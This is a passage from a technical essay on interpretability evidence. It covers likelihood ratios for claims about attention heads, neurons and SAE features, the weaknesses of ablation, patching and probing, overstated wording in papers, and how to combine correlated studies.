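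The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. In one head, all ten features tracked the subject of the text and promoted words that suited it. The researchers counted this as several jobs because the subjects were unrelated, but they conceded that it could be a single "context" head. The survey also ranked features by how strongly a head writes them, so it doesn't measure how often they occur. One of the three name movers in the Mary circuit was a candidate for a single job, which the researchers described as copying, usually of names. Some other heads in the circuit showed no features that matched their reported roles, perhaps because those roles are not their main ones.

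More recent work has studied heads in larger models and on more varied text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that displays a head's attention over a broad sample of text, and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One of the heads they chose was already known to measure the width of the current line of text. In the broad sample, it also did two unrelated things. It attended from "776" to "1" when the model read "1776" as those two tokens, and it connected the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The vectors that determine where the head attends and what it writes fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues don't report how common each behaviour is. But split words are probably much more common than line breaks in most text, so the head's activity would be poor evidence that the model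 is measuring a line.

Researchers had studied another head as the one that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of its strongest examples in the broad sample was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to pick out whatever the model is about to mention again, which includes the answers to such questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single job, broader than its old label, but they are not fully convinced and lack a description precise enough to check against every example.

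A third head supports a strong forward inference but a weak reverse one. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a certain country when one of them is not. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. In ordinary text, however, many of the head's examples were hard to fit to this pattern, and some did not involve places at all. The 98% rate covers only sentences designed to engage the function. How often the head is active in all other cases is unknown, and from the examples the rate doesn't look small.

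Other recent results are less direct. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies "general-purpose" heads in several translation models. Modifying these heads' attention could improve performance on different linguistic problems and language pairs. Studies disagree on whether heads become less selective as models grow. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* holds that larger models pack more functions into each head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, suggest instead that heads in larger models have narrower roles, which makes them easier to predict. They had a language model write short programs to predict where each head attends, and tested the programs on new stories. The average overlap between predicted and actual attention was 69% in GPT-2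 small, 74% in a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 79% in one with 3 billion.

This is weak evidence for specialisation. Programs that attend mainly to the first token describe many GPT-2 heads well, but heads often attend to that token when they have little to contribute. The overlap score covers the whole attention pattern, so a program could score well on a mostly inactive head while missing what the head does on the few tokens where it matters. The stories were also very simple, so testing on them would not reveal functions that a head performs only on other kinds of text.

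### What the strongest examples measure

Labels for neurons and features usually start from the inputs that activate them most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write that perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people such inputs and ask whether the label fits. The score is then the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the labelled concept. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall, though many readers would expect the name precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

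This is the probability of the function given extreme activity. It resembles P(X | Z), the quantity that a reverse inference estimates, but most activity is not extreme. Suppose that the invented head's 20 strongest activations, out of the 125, all occur during copying. A rater would find that the label fits every time, yet the probability of copying given ordinary activity would still be 24% or less. The score also depends on how common copying is in the text that the examples came from, as the BERT result illustrates. It includes neither of the two rates in the likelihood ratio, so a reader can't adjust it for a different setting.

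A test that uses only the inputs that activate a neuron also accepts labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The mistake is visible only when the test includes the other three pictures, which show animals but don't activate the neuron.

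To find measures that catch such errors, they corrupted correct labels by either deleting half of the places where the concept occurred or adding false ones, then checked whether each measure's score fell. Five of 18 measures passed both tests, including the ordinary correlation between label and activity. Scores based only on strong activations failed, as did scores based on the common mix of the strongest examples and random ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) accordingly replaces ratings of the strongest inputs with a correlation over all inputs, which includes weak activations and inputs that fit the label but do not activate the neuron.

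Correlation is a good way to compare labels, but it does not measure selectivity, because it also depends on how common the labeled cases are. For the invented head, the correlation is about 0.33 when copying makes up 5% of cases. If copying made up half of all cases, and the head still responded to copying and non-copying cases at the same rates, the correlation would be 0.52 and the likelihood ratio would still be 6.

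### Measuring the two rates

Estimating the ratio itself takes a simple survey of the component's behaviour:

1. Decide what counts as active. For a head, this might be an output above a certain size, or a certain rise in the model's error when researchers remove the head.
2. Draw positions at random from the kind of text that the inference will cover, with no more than one from each document, since positions in the same document tend to resemble each other.
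3. Have someone judge whether the function is engaged at each position, without seeing whether the component is active.
4. Look up the component's activity and count the four combinations.

For the invented head, 1,000 positions might give this table:

| | Copying | Not copying |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 30 | 95 |
| Inactive | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The ratio of 6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 to 8.1. With 100 positions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 2.4 to 15, which is too wide to tell weak evidence from strong. Rare functions therefore need many labels. Researchers can reduce the number somewhat by labelling separate random samples of active and inactive positions, then weighting each sample by how common that kind of position is. The active sample must cover the whole range of activity, not just the strongest examples.

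The blind judgement in the third step prevents circularity. A judge who knows that a supposed copying head is active will look harder for something it could be copying, and most long texts contain a candidate. The judge also needs a standard for copying that doesn't depend on the head. If the next word repeats an earlier one, the model may have copied it or predicted it from general knowledge. Changing the earlier word and checking whether the prediction changes too would help distinguish the two.

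Gould and colleagues break down what the successor head does in ordinary text, weighting each use by how much the head helps. In a table comparing when the head acts with when succession occurs, their breakdown fills the row where the head acts. A full table would also need the cases where succession occurs and the head does nothing.

Base rates are far easier to measure in models than in brain imaging. Researchers can record every activation of every component over millions of tokens, so they can measure base rates almost exactly, whereas Neurosynth has to estimate them from the locations that researchers chose to report. Even before anyone has labelled anything, a component's base rate limits its likelihood ratio. If a component is active in half of all cases, then for any function that occurs in 5% of cases, the component must be active in at least 47% of the cases without the function,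 so its ratio can't exceed about 2.1.

Deciding what the functions are is at least as hard in interpretability as in psychology. Brain researchers have databases with shared, if coarse, vocabularies, but interpretability has no agreed list of functions. The "context" head in GPT-2 small has one job or many depending on how finely the list divides them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that earlier methods compared components with a fixed set of concepts and could miss anything outside it. Newer methods let a language model describe a component in its own words, but the descriptions are often too general. In the first large attempt, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a second model predicted the neurons' activity from the descriptions. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A low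 score could mean that the description was poor, that the second model predicted badly, or that the neuron has no single function.

The ratio can also depend on the choice of text, so one measured on web pages may not hold for computer code or chatbot conversations. It also applies only to the model it was measured in, since the component with a given role may differ or be absent in another model.

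### Smaller units and missed cases

Poldrack's smaller cubes had higher likelihood ratios than his larger ones. SAE features should have a similar advantage over whole heads and neurons, because nearly all of an SAE's features are zero on any given input. For example, a finer unit might help with the line-width head. The head's overall activity doesn't distinguish years, split words and line breaks, but the three behaviours produce different outputs, so a feature that responded to only one kind of output could tell them apart. Luger and colleagues note that a single neuron's meanings can't be separated by output in this way. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so separating its meanings requires other neurons.

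A narrow feature may be less reliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often features respond to text that should activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a small Gemma model from Google. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth.

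Poor test passages do not seem to explain the failures. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged 83% of the real examples the same way.

Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the test covered the features most likely to pass. Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of the 10,000 features they first sampled, leaving out those that were too rare or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The test is also easier to pass because the new passages imitate what already activates the feature. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responded only to requests about weapons, the language model would write more requests about weapons, and the feature would score well despite missing every request about fraud. The rate that matters for a reverse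 inference, P(Z | X) for the function as labelled, may therefore be lower than the measured one. One known cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature activates instead.

SAEs that divide activations into more features miss more often. In Tian and colleagues' tests, SAEs with 65,000 features responded to 92–94% of the new passages on average, and SAEs with a million features to 85–87%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, question whether the number of features is the cause. They studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero, and checked whether a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. When they varied the total number of features and the number kept separately in GPT-2, the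 total made little difference, but raising the number kept from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate at which rare features stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497. Many rare features score only just high enough to be kept, so a small change of wording is enough for other features to outscore them.

The two studies disagree on this point. Tian and colleagues found that features were slightly more reliable in SAEs that kept more of them active, but they used a different model, mostly different kinds of SAE, and newly written passages instead of paraphrases. They also left out the rarest features, while the decline that Huang, Jiang and colleagues report is concentrated in rare ones. Each result may be correct for its own setting.

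The paraphrase study also allows a rough estimate of selectivity. Its "rare" features are active on less than 5% of the model's internal activation vectors, and in the largest SAE they survived 58.5% of paraphrases. Treating this as the rate at which a feature responds to its function gives a likelihood ratio of at least 0.585 divided by 0.05, or about 12, twice that of the invented head. "Common" features, which are active at least half the time, survived 95.6% of paraphrases, but they are less informative because their high base rate limits the ratio to about 2 for any uncommon function. The figure of 12 is optimistic because the paraphrase test leaves out texts that contain the concept but did not activate the feature before paraphrasing. It also assumes that the feature has a function to detect, and SAEs can produce readable features even from networks with random weights.

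Missed cases do little to weaken an inference from a feature's activity. A feature that responds to 60% of the relevant cases and 1% of the others still has a likelihood ratio of 60. Missed cases matter much more when someone infers from a feature's inactivity that a function is absent. For a rare feature with a response rate of 58.5%, inactivity has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43, which lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.30. If a "harmful requests" feature of this kind were inactive, that would be weak evidence that a request was harmless. Tian and colleagues propose studying groups of features that might cover a concept together. Counting the function as present whenever any feature in the group is active would catch some of the missed cases, but it would also include every feature's false alarms.

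## What a single study adds

The likelihood ratios of heads, neurons and features measure how strongly a component's activity supports the conclusion that its function is engaged, assuming that the component has that function. Studies provide the evidence for this assumption, and each study's result has its own likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood ratio of a method

Let C be a function claim, such as "this head copies names". Let a positive result be whatever the method counts as support for C, such as a large drop in accuracy after ablation. The method's likelihood ratio for a positive result is

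P(positive | C true) / P(positive | C false).

The top of the fraction is the method's hit rate and the bottom is its false-positive rate. A negative result has a separate ratio, P(negative | C true) / P(negative | C false), which is below 1 for any method whose hit rate is higher than its false-positive rate.

Suppose an ablation test flags 80% of the heads that do a certain job and 20% of those that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a head does the job by 4, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.25. If a researcher suspected a particular head beforehand and gave it even odds, a positive result would raise the probability to 80%. But researchers often test every head and report the ones that stand out. If 3 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small do the job, the test will flag on average 2.4 of them and 28.2 of the others, so a flagged head has only an 8% chance of doing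 the job. Flagging all three would raise this to just 10%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 2% instead would raise it to 46%.

No one seems to have published an estimate of this ratio for any of the standard methods. To measure it, researchers would need many components whose functions they already knew for certain, and real models don't provide them. As a partial substitute, they can test a method on a network that cannot contain the function, where every positive result is false, or on a small network where they can establish independently where the function is.

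### Probes, labels and untrained networks

A method's likelihood ratio depends on which version of the claim it is used to test. A probe's success on new examples is strong evidence that a component carries information about X but much weaker evidence that it computes X, because the information may already be in the input and persist to the probed layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how little computation a successful probe requires. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that an interpretability method produces from a system known to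 lack the relevant mechanism.

The paper's basic example is a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the vectors for each sentence. They then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that a correction would remove these weak correlations. However, a simple probe trained on the same vectors also did better than chance on sentences it had not seen. A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector, so "dreadful" and "delightful" remain distinguishable. The activations therefore do carry information about sentiment, and the probe result would be a false positive only for the claim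 that the network has learned to work out sentiment.

To separate the two claims, the researchers propose comparing the trained model with randomised copies of itself instead of with guessing. They apply the same method to B copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. They tried the test on three probing tasks:

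- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies at identifying nouns, verbs and so on.
- **Geography.** Here the copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, kept their trained word vectors and had random weights everywhere else. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers slightly improved on the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random results.

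As in the dispute over the cingulate, the geography result combines a huge test statistic with a modest effect. Most of the location information the probe could recover was already in the word vectors.

At a threshold of 0.05, a randomised network passes this test about 5% of the time, so a test that never missed a real effect would have a likelihood ratio of 20. This ratio applies only when the alternative is a random network. The usual alternative to "this head copies names" is that another part of the same trained model does the copying, and randomised copies don't show how often a method wrongly credits the head in that case. The researchers call the comparison a low bar and suggest other baselines for other questions, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model.

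Labelling a component from the examples that activate it most strongly is a weak test of whether it responds to X, and the method can also produce plausible labels for untrained networks. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in the dead-salmon paper, found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers. Joshi and colleagues cite the same work to show that automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description predicts when a feature will activate on new text, can be high even on random structure. A high score is therefore good evidence that the feature responds to something describable, but not that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

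The dead-salmon paper sorts failures of this sort into four kinds:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed, data or settings, or is a chance success among many tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** The study measures one thing, such as whether a probe can read a concept, and reports another, such as that the network computes it.

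The film-review example combines the first and last. More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and comparison with randomised networks reveals many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to remove, and the researchers consider it the more fundamental problem. It affects methods that intervene on the model as well as those that only observe it.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. A positive result can be misleading because removing one part may disturb others. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted the song by upsetting downstream circuits. Ablating a head in a trained model is more like the sudden silencing, because the rest of the model is not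 retrained afterward.

The damage may also be less specific than it first appears. Quirke screened a Qwen model for heads whose removal hurt arithmetic more than other kinds of question, and found a group dominated by one head. In a later test on 120 prompts, the model lost about 9% of its exact answers in arithmetic after the ablation, but it also lost up to 10% on the control questions, mostly on those about clock times. The head seems to support the chosen answer in general.

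A negative result from ablation is often weak evidence too. The dead-salmon paper illustrates this with a small network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so testing them one at a time gives two negative results, even though each unit can produce the output by itself. Redundancy of this kind is common in real models. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a study that zeroed BERT's 144 heads one by one found that most contributed very little.

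Removing several components together can reveal the redundancy. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice planning a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

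Researchers also test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. In the tiny network, a circuit containing only A passes this test perfectly, and it would do equally well if A were the only route from input to output. The result therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between "A is the mechanism" and "A is one of two mechanisms". A preference for small circuits adds to the problem because it selects A or B alone. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 does distinguish the two hypotheses, because the output becomes 1, which could not happen if A were the only route. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

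Patching tests whether a component's activation can change the output in the expected way. It doesn't show that the component is necessary, or that no other component could produce the same change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that when a patch replaces only an activation's value along a chosen direction, the change may come through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A component that outputs two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later part of the model uses it. The second number is always 0, though a positive value would make later parts favour "Mary". A researcher looking for a direction that separates the names might choose the diagonal, which gives both numbers equal weight. Patching along it from a Mary sentence into a John sentence turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number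 is now positive, so the model answers "Mary" through a dormant path, although this component has no influence on the answer in normal operation. Patching the whole output would expose the mistake, because it would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind patching: that there are no such dormant paths, that the chosen components cover every relevant causal path, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. Results also depend on the replacement input, the output measure, and the set of layers patched. Choosing among these after seeing the results raises the false-positive rate. Suppose one version of a patching test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, for a ratio of 8. If a researcher tries five independent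 versions and reports any success, the false-positive rate rises to 41% and the ratio falls to about 2.4.

### Moving an operation to another prompt

Quirke's clock-time head passed three usual checks (ablation, decoding and repair), but it transferred general context instead of the instruction to add. It was one case in a broader test of whether heads that pass all three checks also hold an operation that works in another prompt.

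The test used three chatbot models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The five types of question covered arithmetic, number comparisons, properties of digits such as odd or prime, dates, and clock times. For each model and question type, Quirke zeroed the heads one at a time and kept the five whose removal did the most selective damage. With factual questions added as a control, this produced a cleanly selective set in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type. Simple classifiers predicted the question type from the outputs of such sets with accuracies from 0.76 to 0.93.

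For the transfer, Quirke took a head's activation from one prompt, such as "which is largest?", and put it into a matched prompt that asked for the opposite, "which is smallest?". If the head held the operation, the model should switch to the largest number. The transfer had to change the top-ranked answer, not just slightly raise the probability of the largest number, and its effect had to exceed that of the controls. In one control, the two prompts required the same operation. In another, they required different operations but had the same answer. A third put back the prompt's own activation, to check that patching itself did no harm.

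Quirke ran the full test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, covering all three models and all five types, and found no clean transfer. The paper reports eight representative tests, on six single heads and two sets of five, all of which had passed the three earlier checks. For one Llama head involved in digit questions, restoring the activation in its own prompt repaired all the damage, but moving it to another prompt raised the log-probability of the transferred answer by only 0.001. Moving the activations of two comparison heads in Llama lowered that log-probability, by 0.21 and 0.02. Two tests on dates in Mistral changed it by less than 0.01. In the other three tests the scores changed, but they changed by similar amounts in the controls.

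The more often the test would miss an operation that was there, the less these failures should lower confidence that the heads hold one. If the test never gave a false positive, a failure would lower a prior of 0.5 to 0.09 if it detected 90% of real cases, but only to 0.44 if it detected 20%. Quirke ran two positive controls that bear on the detection rate, and both added a direction to the residual stream instead of swapping a head's activation.

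In the first, Quirke averaged Qwen's activations over prompts with worked examples of a comparison task, then added the average to its activations on a prompt that did not specify the task. Success rose from 27% to 80%. But when the prompt asked for the opposite task, adding the same average never changed the outcome. The head tests were harder in the same way, because their prompts also stated which operation to perform.

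The second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10. Quirke trained it from three random starting points, and all three versions learned the task perfectly. In one version, a compact internal state determined the operation. Altering that state made the model switch operations 94% of the time, up from 4%, compared with 33% for the strongest random alteration. The other two versions formed no strong state of this kind, so the method could not be tested on them. Overriding an explicit instruction is therefore possible in principle, but one toy model is weak evidence about the detection rate for heads in a large one.

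Quirke also tried longer calculations in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c. The choice between plus and minus was easy to decode, but adding the corresponding direction to the activations never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95% interval includes true rates of up to 10.9%, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one. In one of the two ways, the intervention barely affected the model. A matching attempt in Llama failed before the test itself began.

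Quirke therefore concludes that evidence from ablation, probes, repair and transfer can disagree, not that portable operations are absent. These operations may lie in MLPs, in directions of the residual stream or in groups of heads. The tests covered only 25 questions of each kind, in fixed wording, and did not include larger models. The head results also lack complete confidence intervals. A transfer may also fail because the model uses different machinery for the second prompt. Rohr, Crovella and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, argue that circuits differ from prompt to prompt even within one task.

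The transfer test also covers a narrower claim than "this head computes". A head that adds might output the sum without holding an instruction to add. Moving its output would then transfer a number, and the head would fail the test even though it computes the sum. The results are therefore more informative about the three usual checks than about the heads.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

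A study carries more weight if its positive result would be surprising if the claim were false. Hu and colleagues give advice to this effect in their proposed logic of inference for interpretability. They say researchers should state the operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay the same. Many kinds of damage could lower a model's accuracy, but few would turn "fifth" into "eighth" in the way that Gould and colleagues predicted for successor heads.

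The proposal has six principles, starting with the idea that every inference depends on how researchers measure. Another principle distinguishes information that is present from information that is used, and a third distinguishes a component's relevance from the operation it performs. Under the other three, researchers should treat the choice of unit (neuron, head or circuit) as a hypothesis, work out how the components' roles depend on one another, and look for what stays the same when the model, task or training run changes. Their findings may lead them to reconsider the choice of unit, because an algorithm can remain stable while the heads that carry it out change. The principles help identify what a result leaves open, but they don't quantify how much it should change anyone's mind.

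### Wording that outruns the method

A reader who takes a function claim from an abstract may not know which version of it the study tested. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues tried to measure the difference between each claim's wording and the method behind it. They used a three-step scale based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest step is association, which a successful probe can show. The middle step is the effect of an intervention, such as an ablation. The highest is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened on the same input under a different intervention. They placed both the method and the wording of each claim on this scale. For wording, "predicts" was on the lowest step, "mediates" in the middle, and "encodes" or "computes" at the top.

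Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The wording was two steps too strong in 12.4% of the scored claims, typically when a paper described a successful probe as showing that the model "encodes" something. The average rate of overstatement was highest in papers on circuits, at 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

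These figures depend heavily on the coding. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human supervision. When seven models repeated it under fixed instructions, their estimates of the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus's own estimate fell to 42%. All seven agreed on the strength of the wording for only about a third of the claims. The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and they treated "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists. Excluding the cases that rested only on such conventions lowers the rate of overstatement to 47%. The paper's own usage also varies, since its checklist for practitioners classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

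Joshi and colleagues warn that the rate does not measure how many findings are wrong. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding used overstated wording, but its results were strong and several groups have replicated them. Someone weighing a study can therefore take the likelihood ratio from the experiment and disregard the verb used to state the claim.

Lin and Liu looked for a statement of the assumptions under which an experiment would support a causal claim. They examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods, including the work on the Mary circuit. None had a section on these assumptions; six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without saying what would make it so. Only two clearly separated the score from the causal claim, and both were mainly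 critiques of existing methods.

Unstated assumptions can turn out to be false. For example, claims about individual features often rely on the assumption that an SAE recovers the model's one true set of features. Lin and Liu cite evidence against this from a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

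The audit can't show how often papers omit a dedicated section on their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Two coders also found no such section in an additional sample of 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would hardly appear. They agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Lin and Liu want to borrow the dedicated section from economics, but a paper can state its assumptions without one.

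### Explanations that need only be useful

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue for a different standard, in which researchers choose measurable tasks where success would advance an ultimate goal, and judge methods by the resulting behaviour instead of by scores for internal structure. On this view, a direction that reliably makes a model refuse dangerous requests is valuable whether or not the model represents refusal there. Successes include helping grandmasters improve with concepts extracted from a chess program.

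Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the test but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when the question is paraphrased, and probes built on SAE features that fail when the data change. The dead-salmon paper is closer to the pragmatic view. It treats explanations as models, judges them by how well they support prediction and control, and accepts that different purposes call for different explanations. But it says a test of usefulness needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty, because a method can seem useful on a task that a randomised network would handle equally well. It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses and need not confirm them.

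The pragmatic standard makes some of the stronger function claims unnecessary. A company that uses a feature to flag harmful requests doesn't have to show that the feature computes harmfulness. It does need to know how often the feature is active on harmful requests and how often on harmless ones in the traffic it will receive, which are the two rates in the feature's own likelihood ratio.

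## When agreement between studies adds up

Interpretability researchers rarely base a claim about what a component does on a single experiment. They may ablate an attention head, patch it and examine what it attends to, and other groups may then repeat some of these tests. How strongly agreement between the results supports the claim depends on why they agree.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The earlier ablation test had a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose three studies apply such a test to a head that may copy names, and all three results are positive. In the ideal case the ratios multiply, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Even odds then become 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the head is one of 144, only three of which copy names, one positive result raised the probability from 2% to 8%, and three would raise it to 58%.

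The ideal case requires conditional independence. Let C be the claim, and let E1 and E2 be positive results from two studies. The ratios multiply if both of these equations hold:

P(E1 and E2 | C) = P(E1 | C) × P(E2 | C)

P(E1 and E2 | not C) = P(E1 | not C) × P(E2 | not C).

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gives the product of the two likelihood ratios. The upper equation means that, among heads that copy names, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass the other. The lower equation means the same for heads that don't copy names.

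Results that satisfy both equations are still correlated overall. A researcher who gives the claim even odds expects the first study to be positive with probability 0.5. A positive result raises the probability of the claim to 0.8, which raises the probability that the second study will be positive to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Schlosshauer and Wheeler, citing earlier work by Danks and Glymour, give the general rule that under conditional independence, the correlation between two results is the product of each result's correlation with the hypothesis. Here each result has a correlation of 0.6 with the claim, so their correlation with each other is 0.36. Studies that are each sensitive to the truth will tend to agree, so agreement is not by itself a sign that they share a flaw.

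When the equations fail, the combined ratio is still a product, but the second factor has to take the first result into account:

[P(E1 | C) / P(E1 | not C)] × [P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | not C and E1)].

Studies with positive results can share a great deal without weakening the evidence, provided they don't share the errors that would make a false claim look true. Suppose the three tests are independent for heads that copy names, but always agree on other heads because the same thing misleads all three. Three positives then have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 2.6, lower than the ratio of 4 from a single positive. If the tests instead always agree when the claim is true and are independent when it is false, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.008 = 100, higher than if they were independent in both cases.

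Fitelson (2001), in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, counts two results as independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it to the same degree whether or not one already knows the other. As Schupbach (2018) explains in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Fitelson treats conditional independence as sufficient for this, and shows that when two results are independent in this sense and each supports the hypothesis, they support it more strongly together than either does alone.

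The definition depends on how one measures support. In the ideal case, the three positive results raise the probability of the claim from 0.50 to 0.80, then to 0.94 and then to 0.98. The third study seems to contribute almost nothing if support is measured by the rise in probability. Fitelson's condition requires it to contribute as much as the first, which it does if support is measured by the likelihood ratio. Under this condition, a new method also adds no support merely by being new. Repeating a study adds as much as changing its method if, given whether the claim is true, the first result doesn't help predict the second.

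### The effective number of studies

Studies can also depend on one another to some degree. Suppose n studies all estimate the same quantity, such as how far a model's accuracy falls when researchers ablate a certain head. Each estimate has variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, perhaps because the studies use similar prompts. The variance of their average is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

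Inside the square brackets on the left, nσ² is the sum of the variances. The other term is the sum of the covariances, ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If k estimates were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the effective number of studies:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten studies whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent studies. As the number of studies n grows, the equivalent number of independent studies k approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging reduces the errors specific to each study but not the error they share.

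| Correlation | 3 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If some pairs of studies are more strongly correlated than others, the average correlation over all pairs can replace ρ, as long as every study has the same variance and weight.

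The formula describes the precision of an average, and it applies to evidence for a claim only under particular assumptions. Suppose the estimates are normally distributed, with one mean if the claim is true and another if it is false, and with the same variance and correlation in both cases. The combined likelihood ratio is then the ratio that one study with the average result would provide, raised to the power k. If that study's ratio would be 4, ten independent studies give 4¹⁰, which is over a million. Ten studies with a correlation of 0.5 give 4 to the power 1.8, about 12, and adding more studies with the same average could not raise this above 16.

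The correlation in the formula is between the studies' errors, with the truth of the claim held fixed. Using the overall correlation instead would discount studies for agreeing about a fact. In the ideal case of the three ablation tests, the overall correlation was 0.36, which would make the formula count three independent studies as 1.7.

### A flaw that all the studies share

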